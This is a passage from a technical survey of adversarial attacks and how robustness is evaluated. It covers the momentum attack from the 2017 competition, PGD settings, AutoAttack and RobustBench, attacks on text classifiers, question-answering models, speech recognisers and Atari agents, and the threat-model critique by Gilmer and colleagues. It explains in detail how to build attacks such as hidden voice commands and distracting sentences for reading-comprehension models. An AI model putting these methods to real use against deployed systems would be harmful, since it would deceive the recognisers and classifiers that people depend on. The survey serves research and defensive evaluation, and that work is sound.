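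The winning attack added momentum to the basic iterative method. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gives its settings for the untargeted track as ten steps and a decay factor μ of 1. At each step it updates a running total g of the gradients and moves the image in the direction of its signs:

g ← μ·g + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁, then x ← x + (ε/10)·sign(g)

If a pixel's normalised gradient is +0.6 at the first step and −0.2 at the second, the basic method raises the pixel's value and then lowers it, while the momentum method raises it both times because the two gradients sum to +0.4. This makes the attack less dependent on quirks of the network that supplies the gradients. TSAIL also computed the gradients on a weighted combination of eight networks, since an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool an unknown one.

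One of the eight was a defended network that the organisers had entered as a baseline. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains that the network's developers had published it after the first round, which allowed white-box attacks on it. The contest's "black-box" label was therefore wrong for this defence. The network kept 77.3% accuracy on average but only 1.9% against the most effective attack.

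The ranking was also soon out of date. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an attack with an average success rate of 73.0% against the top three defences and three baseline networks, compared with 66.4% for TSAIL's attack.

### Two more public tests

Mądry's group ran a public challenge to attack its MNIST network. The white-box leaderboard ranked attacks by how far they reduced the network's accuracy within an L∞ budget of 0.3. Anyone could check the group's claim with a better attack, but only for that norm. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) concludes that Mądry's defence is highly susceptible to L2 and L0 perturbations, although it had done well against PGD in L2.

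The Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018 (formerly NIPS) allowed attackers to query each defence, which returned only labels. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes tracks for defences, targeted attacks and untargeted attacks, as in 2017. The images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The organisers used the five best untargeted attacks to measure the smallest L2 change that fooled each defence.

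Attacks on the winning defence, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), needed changes 11.41% larger on average than attacks on the runner-up. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-placed targeted attack, reports, based on correspondence, that most winning defences used variations of ensemble adversarial training. None of them seems to have used a denoiser like the 2017 winner's.

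| | 2017 competition | MNIST challenge | 2018 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label or a given one | Any wrong label | Any wrong label or a given one |
| Norm | L∞ | L∞ | L2 |
| Budget | 4 to 16 (0–255 scale) | 0.3 (0–1 scale) | None; smaller changes score better |
| Access to the target | None | Parameters | Labels for chosen inputs |
| Success measure | Average over all opponents | Accuracy that remains | Size of the smallest successful change |
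| Left out | White-box attacks, queries, other norms | Other norms, attackers without the parameters | White-box attacks, scores, other norms |

Kurakin and colleagues call their contest a much better simulation of real security than a designer's own tests. It gave attackers a reason to try hard, but each team had to write one program to use against all the defences. The contest therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who studies a single defence and adapts to it.

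### A template for reporting an attack

A complete report of an attack states the goal, the norm and budget, the attacker's knowledge and queries, the settings of the algorithm, and how the researchers counted success. The strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on their MNIST network fills in the template like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label |
| Norm | L∞ |
| Budget | 0.3 |
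| Pixel scale | 0 to 1 |
| Knowledge of the model | All parameters |
| Knowledge of the defence | Full; the gradients come from the defended network |
| Queries | No limit; 100 × 20 = 2,000 gradient calculations per image |
| Algorithm and steps | PGD, 100 steps |
| Restarts | 20 random starting points |
| Success measure | Accuracy on the altered test digits: 89.3% |

The template should also give the accuracy on unaltered images, here 98.8%, and the version of any library used. Version numbering rules differ between libraries. CleverHans raises the first part of its version number when a correction changes test results, so results are comparable if that part matches. Foolbox results are comparable only if the first two parts match.

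Steps and restarts are the entries that papers can most easily omit, since the attack's name stays the same whatever they are. With several starting points, an attack normally counts an image as fooled if any of its runs succeeds. Mądry and colleagues tested the same network with four combinations:

| Steps | Starting points | Gradient calculations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
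| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

All four attacks are "PGD with ε = 0.3", but the error rate ranges from 6.8% to 10.7%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) shows that ordinary PGD could be made stronger still by changing the optimiser, step size and loss function. These changes reduced the accuracy of the MNIST challenge network to 88.21%, which would have ranked first on the leaderboard.

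The four-pixel classifier shows an extreme case. Suppose an attacker wants it to label the grey image C, has an L∞ budget of 0.2 and raises every pixel by 0.04 per step. Three steps add 0.12, less than the 0.15 needed, so the attack fails. Four steps add 0.16, so it succeeds. "PGD with ε = 0.2" describes both attacks accurately, so a paper that gave only that description could report either result.

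### From single attacks to a standard test

From 2020, many researchers stopped choosing the settings themselves. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in their loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change, and the fourth, the Square Attack, uses only the model's scores. A network counts as correct on an image only if it withstands all four. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain networks, but at least one always worked well.

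AutoAttack keeps the same settings for every model, data set and norm, so its name specifies the steps and restarts, but the reader still needs the norm and the budget. Because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack doesn't adapt to a defence, so its results are only upper limits on accuracy.

In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defended models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard shows the best known accuracy estimate for each model next to the AutoAttack result, so results from stronger attacks can correct those from the standard test.

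*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024. They were divided into four tracks, each with its own data set, norm and budget. In the largest track, CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8 out of 255, the most robust model labelled 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Mądry's 2017 network scored 87.3% and 45.8% with the same budget. The improvement in robustness is probably larger than that, because Mądry's group used a weaker attack. The most robust model still mislabels about a quarter of the images under attack, although the task has only ten classes.

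Bunzel objects that papers on defences rarely report how accurate an undefended model would be. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5% accuracy on unaltered images, 5.9 percentage points higher than the leading defence. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design and training data, so an undefended model of the same design is a fairer comparison.

### Which libraries are still maintained

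Some of the libraries that made these names standard are no longer updated regularly. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 tools on 21 January 2026 and counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the previous 180 days. Only five were active: ART, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. ART had grown to 74 attacks and 37 defences. CleverHans, with 18 attacks, had last changed in 2023, and Foolbox, with 55, in 2024.

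Old results depend on this code, and some may matter outside research. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) observe that courts have no industry standard for judging whether a developer took reasonable care against adversarial examples. They encourage researchers to test defences with CleverHans and ART, but add that benchmarks alone are not enough. Owotogbe and colleagues advise anyone who uses such tests as evidence to record the exact versions of the tool and the software it ran on.

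AutoAttack's code last changed in 2023, but an inactive library may still work. The lack of updates matters less for a test whose settings are meant to stay fixed than for a library meant to include the latest attacks. AutoAttack could still stop running when the machine-learning software it depends on changes.

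## Applying the categories to text, speech and reinforcement learning

A report of an image attack gives a norm, a budget in pixel values and a goal stated in labels. From 2016 researchers also attacked models that read text, transcribe speech or play video games, and these terms don't always apply to those attacks. Anyone classifying such an attack has to work out what replaces the pixel norm, what "targeted" means for that kind of output, and who judges whether the input's content is still the same.

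### Counting edits in text

An attacker can raise a pixel's value by 0.01, but words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. A network that reads text turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that is not the embedding of any word.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, got around this problem by choosing replacement words from a dictionary. They attacked a recurrent network that labelled film reviews positive or negative. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. For each word it replaces, the attack calculates which way the word's embedding should move to weaken the current label. It then picks the word closest to that direction from the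 10,000 available, and continues with other words until the label changes.

Papernot and colleagues measured distance by the number of words changed, which is an L0 count. Changing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews averaging 71.06 words, flipped the network's label for all 2,000 reviews. The network had been trained on these reviews, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. One altered review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". A reader would probably still take it as negative but would almost certainly notice the odd wording. Papernot and colleagues did not test the altered reviews on readers, and they left making the changes grammatical to future work.

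A count of edits also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing "The flight is now boarding" to "The flight is not boarding" replaces one letter and reverses the message, yet a harmless typing error can have the same L0 distance of one character. A small enough change to a photograph is good evidence that the original label is still correct, but for text an evaluator needs a separate test of meaning.

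Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, built a simple test into their attack on a network that reads news items letter by letter. To find the best replacement of letter a by letter b, the attack compares two entries of the gradient:

estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

If the gradient entry is 0.2 for the current letter and 0.9 for another letter, replacing the first with the second should raise the loss by about 0.7. One gradient calculation is enough to rank every possible swap. The attack rejects a swap if the result is a word in the vocabulary, so it can't change "now" to "not". It can change "mood" to "mooP", which changed the label of one item from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

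The attack could change up to 10% of the characters and needed to change 4.18% on average. To check whether the edits preserved meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label 600 news items, half of them altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered items, so the edits rarely misled people.

Replacing whole words is riskier, since changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the label. So for a classifier that reads whole words, the researchers required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. The constraint on meaning can matter far more than the number of edits allowed.

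### Synonyms and human readers

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, combined several substitutes for the norm. Their attack sees only the model's scores. It keeps a population of 60 altered texts, combines the most successful ones and changes another word in each result, for up to 20 rounds. A replacement has to pass these tests:

- It is among the eight nearest words in a set of embeddings adjusted to place synonyms close together, and within a distance of 0.5.
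- It is among the four candidates that a language model, a program that estimates how likely a sequence of words is, rates most likely in that context.
- The attack changes no more than 20% of the words in a film review, or 25% in a second task.

The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it changed "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the label went from negative to positive. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded only 70% of the time, probably because the sentences it could edit averaged just nine words.

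Twenty volunteers read 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues don't report how often volunteers agreed with the labels of unaltered reviews, so some of the remaining 7.7% may be ordinary disagreement. The volunteers also rated how similar each altered review was to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, near the middle of the scale, which only weakly supports the claim that the texts were "quite similar". The study therefore shows that readers usually recognized the original sentiment, but not that they would overlook the edits.

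"Targeted" means the same thing for text classifiers as it does in the image papers. The entailment task has three labels, and the attack aimed to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, so it was error-specific. But *TextAttack* (2020), a library of attacks on language models, lists its version of the attack as untargeted, so anyone who runs that version may be testing an easier goal than the original paper did.

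The library treats the goal, the permitted edits, the constraints and the search method as separate parts of an attack. Its constraints include limits on the share of words changed, the embedding distance and the language-model ranking, so these substitutes were still in use two years later. None of them guarantees that the text keeps its meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. They succeeded about half the time, but other readers judged that only 58% of the successful texts still had the intended sentiment. If people often fail to preserve the sentiment, readers need to check the results of automatic filters too.

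### Adding a sentence

An attacker can also make a large change to a text without changing the correct answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. In one example, the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. The attacker can add a sentence to the end of the paragraph saying that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. This sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it, so the correct answer is still Prague.

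The main attack changes names, numbers and other key words in the question, invents an answer, and combines the two into a statement. Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The attack then tries up to five versions on the model and keeps the most damaging. Across sixteen models, it lowered the average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

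People's score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute much of the drop to taking the worst of several attempts. A reader who makes mistakes on 5% of questions has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake in five independent attempts. In a fairer comparison, which used one randomly chosen sentence for each question, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen models averaged 46.6.

This attack must leave a human reader's answer unchanged, but no norm limits it. An attacked image classifier reacts to a change that it should ignore, whereas these models overlook a difference between Tesla and Tadakatsu that they should notice. Both attacks are evasion, and a classification based only on the size of the change would miss this distinction.

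The categories for access carry over more easily. The main attack needs the model's answers, while the version with a random sentence needs no access to the model. A third version searches for a sequence of ten words, which need not be grammatical, and needs the model's probabilities. It reduced the average score of four models to 6.7, but its examples transferred less well to other models.

The warning about adaptive attackers also applies to text. Jia and Liang retrained one model on altered paragraphs, which raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning and used different false answers, the score fell to 39.2.

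### Commands that people can't understand

Two kinds of attack on speech recognition differ in what a person is meant to hear. A hidden command should sound like noise to a person, but a machine should recognize it as an instruction. An altered recording should sound the same as the original to a person, but the machine should transcribe it differently.

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) define the attacker's task for hidden commands as finding an input x in a set A for which f(x) = y, where f is the speech recogniser, y is the command and A is the set of sounds that people would not recognise as speech. The definition does not refer to an original recording or a distance from one. Hidden commands are therefore closely related to the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had made for image classifiers.

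In the black-box version, the attacker converts a spoken command into the kind of frequency summary that recognisers commonly use, then converts the summary back into sound. This removes details that help people but that the machine ignores. The researchers played the results to two phones about three metres away and asked crowd workers to transcribe them:

| Command | Phones understood: normal | Phones understood: hidden | People understood: normal | People understood: hidden |
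|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The last row shows why attackers should not be the ones to judge whether their commands are intelligible. The researchers thought their hidden "Call 911" was unintelligible, but people understood it more often than the normal version.

Carlini and colleagues used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, to make commands that were much harder for people to understand. Only one of 377 human transcriptions had the right meaning. Sphinx also recognised a command played over the air, from a loudspeaker to a microphone, in 82 of 100 attempts. But the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room, and preparing the command for that loudspeaker had taken 32 hours. In the phone tests, recognition failed beyond 3.5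 metres. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) likewise describe earlier hidden commands as often tied to one model and to specific microphones and loudspeakers.

### Loudness as a distance

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, started from ordinary recordings and changed them slightly. Digital audio is a list of numbers, 16,000 per second in their experiments, and they measured its loudness in decibels (dB):

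dB(x) = max over i of 20·log₁₀|xᵢ|

The size of a perturbation δ is its loudness in decibels minus that of the recording x, dB(δ) − dB(x). If the largest sample value in the recording is 10,000, a perturbation that peaks at 1,000 measures −20 dB, and one that peaks at 282 measures about −31 dB. This is the L∞ norm on a logarithmic scale, measured relative to the recording, so the same perturbation of 282 measures about −11 dB if the recording peaks at only 1,000.

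Researchers tested a white-box attack on DeepSpeech, a speech recognition network, using 100 recordings and ten randomly chosen wrong transcriptions as targets for each. The attack always succeeded, with a mean perturbation of −31 dB. Most perturbations were between −45 and −15 dB, or 0.6% to 18% of the recording's peak amplitude.

In speech recognition, a targeted attack must make the network transcribe a whole chosen phrase, and a single misspelling counts as failure. An untargeted attack is of little use because it can succeed by merely changing "sentence" to "sentense". Image labels can be classed as the easiest or hardest targets, but there are too many possible phrases to try for speech. Reports of an attack should therefore say how the researchers chose the phrases and how long they were, since each extra character added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Making the network transcribe nothing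 was easier than making it transcribe a phrase, and took less than −45 dB of distortion.

When a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, "targeted" still means that the attacker picks the label in advance. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a speech classifier without knowing its parameters and made it output the label they chose 87% of the time.

An improved attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced the mean perturbation to −38 dB, but it was reliable only against a recogniser that picks the most likely character at each moment. It often failed to produce the exact phrase when the recogniser compared several candidate phrases. A description of the target should therefore include how it turns the network's output into text.

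The altered recordings stopped working when played through a speaker and recorded again. Carlini and Wagner could make them survive MP3 compression, but this required a perturbation about 15 dB louder, or more than five times as large. To do this, they ignored the compression when computing the gradient, a technique from their work with Athalye on breaking image defences.

Carlini and Wagner did not test their recordings on listeners, and peak loudness is a crude guide to what people hear, since a single click and a constant hiss with the same peak have the same size in decibels. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) say in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily hear the perturbations in existing targeted attacks. They replaced plain loudness with auditory masking, the effect by which one sound makes another inaudible,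 and confirmed the result with listeners. Their attack still produced the chosen sentence every time. They also made perturbations that survived simulated room conditions, which is weaker evidence than a test with a real loudspeaker. Decibels are useful for comparing attacks, but showing that nobody can hear a change requires a listening test.

### Choosing when to attack

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games by changing the images that reached the network.

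The frames aren't labelled with correct actions, so the attack treats the policy's highest-rated action as correct and uses the fast gradient sign method to push the policy away from it. The researchers measured the damage by the game score. This is a better measure than the number of changed actions, because some changes are harmless. In Pong, for example, the agent's six actions have only three different effects.

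Perturbations with an L∞ budget of 0.001 on the 0–1 pixel scale often cut the agent's score by half or more. A change of that size is about a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale, so rounding would remove it. The attacker must therefore be able to alter the network's numerical input directly.

Huang and colleagues found that attacks under an L1 limit did the most damage for the same ε, but the comparison favours these attacks because the L1 limit allows every perturbation that the L∞ limit allows, and others. Each observation has 28,224 values (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), and the L1 limit is ε times that number. At ε = 0.001, the limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In Pong, the L1 attack could add a second ball to the image. A person might follow the false ball too, so a small ε doesn't guarantee that the policy made a mistake a human would avoid.

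A norm for each frame also leaves out time. An attacker who may act at only some steps faces this problem:

minimise E[Σ rₜ] subject to ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε at every step, with δₜ ≠ 0 at no more than K steps

Here rₜ is the agent's reward at step t and δₜ is the change to that step's observation. A paper that reports only ε leaves K unknown. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) reported that, in five Atari games, a "strategically-timed attack" that changed about 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as an attack on every step.

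ε and K together don't fully describe the attack, because its effect also depends on timing. A Pong player can recover from a wrong move while the ball is far away, but a wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, to decide when to attack. With ε at 0.001 in both cases, attacking about 120 frames per game when this estimate was high did much more damage than attacking about 125 at regular intervals.

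They also computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it in between, which worked as well as computing one for each frame. A report should therefore state separately how many frames the attacker changes and how many perturbations the attacker computes.

Lin and colleagues' second attack, the "enchanting attack", tries to lead the agent to a chosen state of the game. One program predicts future states, and another plans a series of actions to reach the chosen one. The attacker then makes an adversarial example for each step to induce the planned action. The attack reached its target more than 70% of the time. "Targeted" can therefore refer to a single action or to a situation many steps later, and an attacker may be able to force one action without being able to control the outcome. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a review of attacks on such agents, describes another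 goal, which is to make the agent maximise a reward the attacker chooses.

These attacks also need knowledge that has no counterpart in image classification. Kos and Song's attacker needs the value function, and the enchanting attack needs a way to predict how the game will proceed. Even the "black-box" attackers in Huang and colleagues' experiments could train their own policies in the game the target had learned. Perturbations made for those policies transferred to the target, though usually with less effect than a white-box attack.

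Some later attacks don't alter observations. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes adversarial policies in contests between simulated robots, where the attacker controls the opponent and reliably defeats the victim through seemingly random behaviour. Every observation is genuine, so the norm of the change to the observation is zero however much damage the attack does.

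### Which categories still work

The table applies the image categories to the attacks in this section. The knowledge categories needed the least revision, and the assumption that a small change leaves the content unchanged needed the most.

| Category | Text | Speech | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Changed: number of edits, plus limits on word choice; failed for added sentences | Changed: loudness relative to the recording; failed for hidden commands | Changed: a limit per frame, plus the number and timing of frames; failed for adversarial opponents |
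| A small change as evidence of unchanged content | Failed: readers must judge | Changed: listeners must judge | Unchanged for faint noise; failed for a false ball |
| Any wrong output | Unchanged for classifiers | Unchanged for classifiers; of little use for transcription | Changed: lower total reward |
| One chosen output | Unchanged for classifiers | Unchanged for classifiers; changed for transcription: an exact phrase | Changed: an action, a later state or the attacker's own reward |
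| Knowledge of the model | Unchanged | Unchanged, but includes how the output becomes text | Changed: also covers the value function and the environment |
| Answers from the model | Unchanged: scores, answers or none | Changed: transcriptions can replace labels | Unchanged for transfer attacks, which need none |

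## Checking the allowed change against real attackers

Most of the image attacks described so far limit how much the attacker may change a picture. Researchers chose that limit, and a real attacker may have no reason to respect it. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues reported that they had looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and had found no convincing example. They objected to papers that presented resistance to small perturbations as an improvement in security, though not to research on small perturbations itself.

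### Two definitions and five kinds of input

Gilmer and colleagues use "adversarial example" to mean any input designed to make a model err. Many papers use it more narrowly, to mean a slightly changed copy of an input that the model handled correctly. A spammer who draws an advertisement from scratch to get past an image filter has made an adversarial example only in the broader sense, because there is no original to compare it with.

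By Gilmer and colleagues' count, well over fifty defence papers used the same rules, which follow the narrow definition. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. To show what these rules leave out, the researchers sorted inputs by what the attacker has to preserve:

| Kind of input | What limits the attacker | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
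| Indistinguishable perturbation | Must start from a given input, and nobody may notice the change | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Must start from a given input and keep its content | A pirate alters a pay-per-view boxing match so that a copyright filter misses it |
| Non-suspicious input | Must seem genuine to a person | A television advertisement hides a command to a voice assistant |
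| Content-constrained input | Must carry a certain kind of content or do a certain job | A spammer needs some advertisement to arrive |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

To apply these categories, an evaluator first asks whether the attacker has to start from a particular input. A pirate streaming a boxing match has to show that match, while a spammer can write any advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues point out that Barreno's group had already drawn this distinction for spam.

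It also matters who will see or hear the result, which a norm bound does not take into account. The pirate's viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. A security guard is an opponent and may notice a strange disguise. People who come across an intimate photograph posted to harass its subject are neither on the attacker's side nor opponents.

Changing one detail can move a scenario into a different category. The voice-assistant attack needs a non-suspicious input only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the device announcing a purchase has little reason to disguise the command, so the input is unconstrained. A disguise meant to fool a face-recognition camera has to look natural only if guards are watching.

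Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less visible change can help an attacker go undetected for longer or deny the attack more easily. But an attacker may prefer an invisible change without needing one, and can try a visible change if the invisible one fails. A defence that stops only invisible changes therefore leaves the attacker other options.

### Easier ways to cause the error

Papers on defences often motivated their work with the example of an altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues compared this attack with covering the sign with a picture of another sign, putting a bag over it or knocking it over. Knocking the sign over works on every car, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

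The same comparison weakens other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras could try to design a licence plate that software misreads, but the photograph may then just go to a human reviewer. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat both the software and the reviewer.

The comparison is a good test of whether an attack is likely, but the cheapest attack may not last the longest. A road crew may replace a fallen sign the same day, while a few stickers could stay up for months. An evaluator therefore has to compare how long attacks would last as well as their cost.

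Known attackers mostly behaved as Gilmer and colleagues expected. Pirates cropped videos or filmed a television screen. Malware authors encrypted their programs and varied the code that decrypts them. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it with objects such as a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. The Not Hotdog examples came from a search of Twitter, where people post their successes, so they don't show how often attempts failed.

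### An attack that changes nothing

In the test-set attack, the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes the model misclassifies it. The usual rules allow this, because a perturbation of zero is within every budget. Its success rate is the model's ordinary error rate, which many defences increase.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) report that their ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.6% of unaltered images correctly, while one trained on L∞ adversarial examples labelled 80.2% correctly. Adversarial training therefore helps an attacker who submits ten random unaltered images, because it raises the chance of at least one error from about 54% to 89%.

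Gilmer and colleagues concluded that if a defence increases ordinary errors, researchers should assume it makes the system less secure. They reasoned that a classifier should be easier to attack if it errs on a larger volume of possible inputs. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed, and the paper presents his view in a separate subsection.

He argued that security usually depends on whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against several models, rather than on the volume of errors. For a given image and limit on the change, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered image, which has zero volume in the space of possible images. Yet most undefended networks mislabel it, and an attacker can produce it whenever needed.

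Goodfellow proposed choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If that share is p, then

expected accuracy = (1 − p) · accuracy without attack + p · accuracy under attack

Suppose an undefended model scores 95% without an attack and 0% under attack, while a defended one scores 87% and 45%. The defended model has the higher average score only if attackers supply more than about 15% of inputs. In a real comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold assumes a particular ten-step L∞ attack, and a stronger attack on the defended model would probably raise it.

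Goodfellow is right that a count of errors on ordinary images can't measure security by itself. But his calculation needs an estimate of how often attackers appear and what they do, and Gilmer and colleagues found that most defence papers don't provide one. Attackers can use the test-set attack if they have thousands of harmful pictures to choose from, but they can't rely on it to get a single picture through.

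### Mądry's defence under different rules

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry's group to see how a strong defence fares when the attacker only has to preserve content, which here meant keeping the digit recognisable. Nobody had broken the network's claimed robustness to L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

Their first attack changed only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps away, counted horizontally and vertically, from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The attack could set background pixels to any value, and it reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

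The second attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. The attacker needed no knowledge of the network or its training data, and the network made an error after a median of six queries. A line could make a few digits ambiguous, such as a 1 that starts to look like a 4, but that is unlikely to explain such a low median.

Neither result refutes Mądry's claim, because both attacks went far beyond his budget. Enlarging the budget to include them would not work, because a norm limit that large would also allow the attacker to turn one digit into another, as Gilmer and colleagues note. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 therefore can't serve as a measure of robustness to changes that preserve content.

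### Small changes with large norms

A norm compares pixels in the same position, so moving an object can produce a large distance even if the object stays the same. Suppose the four-pixel classifier from the earlier sections is given part of a striped pattern, with pixels at (0, 1, 0, 1). It scores A at 0, B at −3 and C at −1.2, so it labels the image A. If the pattern moves one pixel to the side, the image becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), B's score rises to 1 and the label changes to B. Every pixel changed by the maximum amount, for an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of 2, although a person would still see the same stripes.

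Engstrom and colleagues tested such changes on real networks. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width or height, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They searched for errors by following the gradient for 200 steps, by taking the worst of ten random changes, and by trying a grid of 775 combinations of angle and position. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks, with figures from a later revision of the paper:

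| Images | Unaltered | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses did better than 200 gradient steps on all three data sets. These networks had no defence, so the pattern was not the sign of gradient masking that it would be in a defended network. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many low peaks as the angle and position change, so a gradient search gets stuck. An evaluator who tests rotations should therefore use a grid, which also needs only the model's answers.

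Training against L∞ attacks gave little protection. Accuracy under the grid search fell from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST and rose only from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts worked much better. Combined with a vote over several randomly moved copies of each image, it raised accuracy under the grid search to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

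Moving an image can cut off part of the object, so Engstrom and colleagues tested images with a black border added to prevent this. Accuracy under the grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so the attack should be classed as content-preserving rather than imperceptible.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, looked for subtler distortions. Their attack gives each pixel of the new image a small displacement (Δu, Δv), which says where in the original to take its value from. If that point lies between pixels, the attack blends the nearest ones. A point three tenths of the way from a pixel of 0.2 to a neighbour of 0.8 gets the value 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The attack then minimises

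loss for the wanted label + τ · Σ √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² ),

where the sum runs over neighbouring pixels p and q, and τ sets the weight of the second term. This term keeps the distortion smooth by penalising neighbours that move differently. It has a gap of its own, since shifting the whole picture by ten pixels would cost nothing.

The attack produced the chosen wrong label at least 98.8% of the time on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. To test whether people could spot the changes, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 answers, the workers chose the altered one 47.0% of the time, plus or minus about 2 points. Guessing would give 50%, so they did slightly better than chance, and they might have done better still with more time.

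The distortions succeeded between 28% and 50% of the time against networks with three kinds of adversarial training, while the two pixel-based attacks never exceeded 23%. But the pixel-based attacks had to stay within the L∞ budgets used in training, and the distortions did not. The comparison therefore shows a gap in the training, not that distortion is a stronger method in general.

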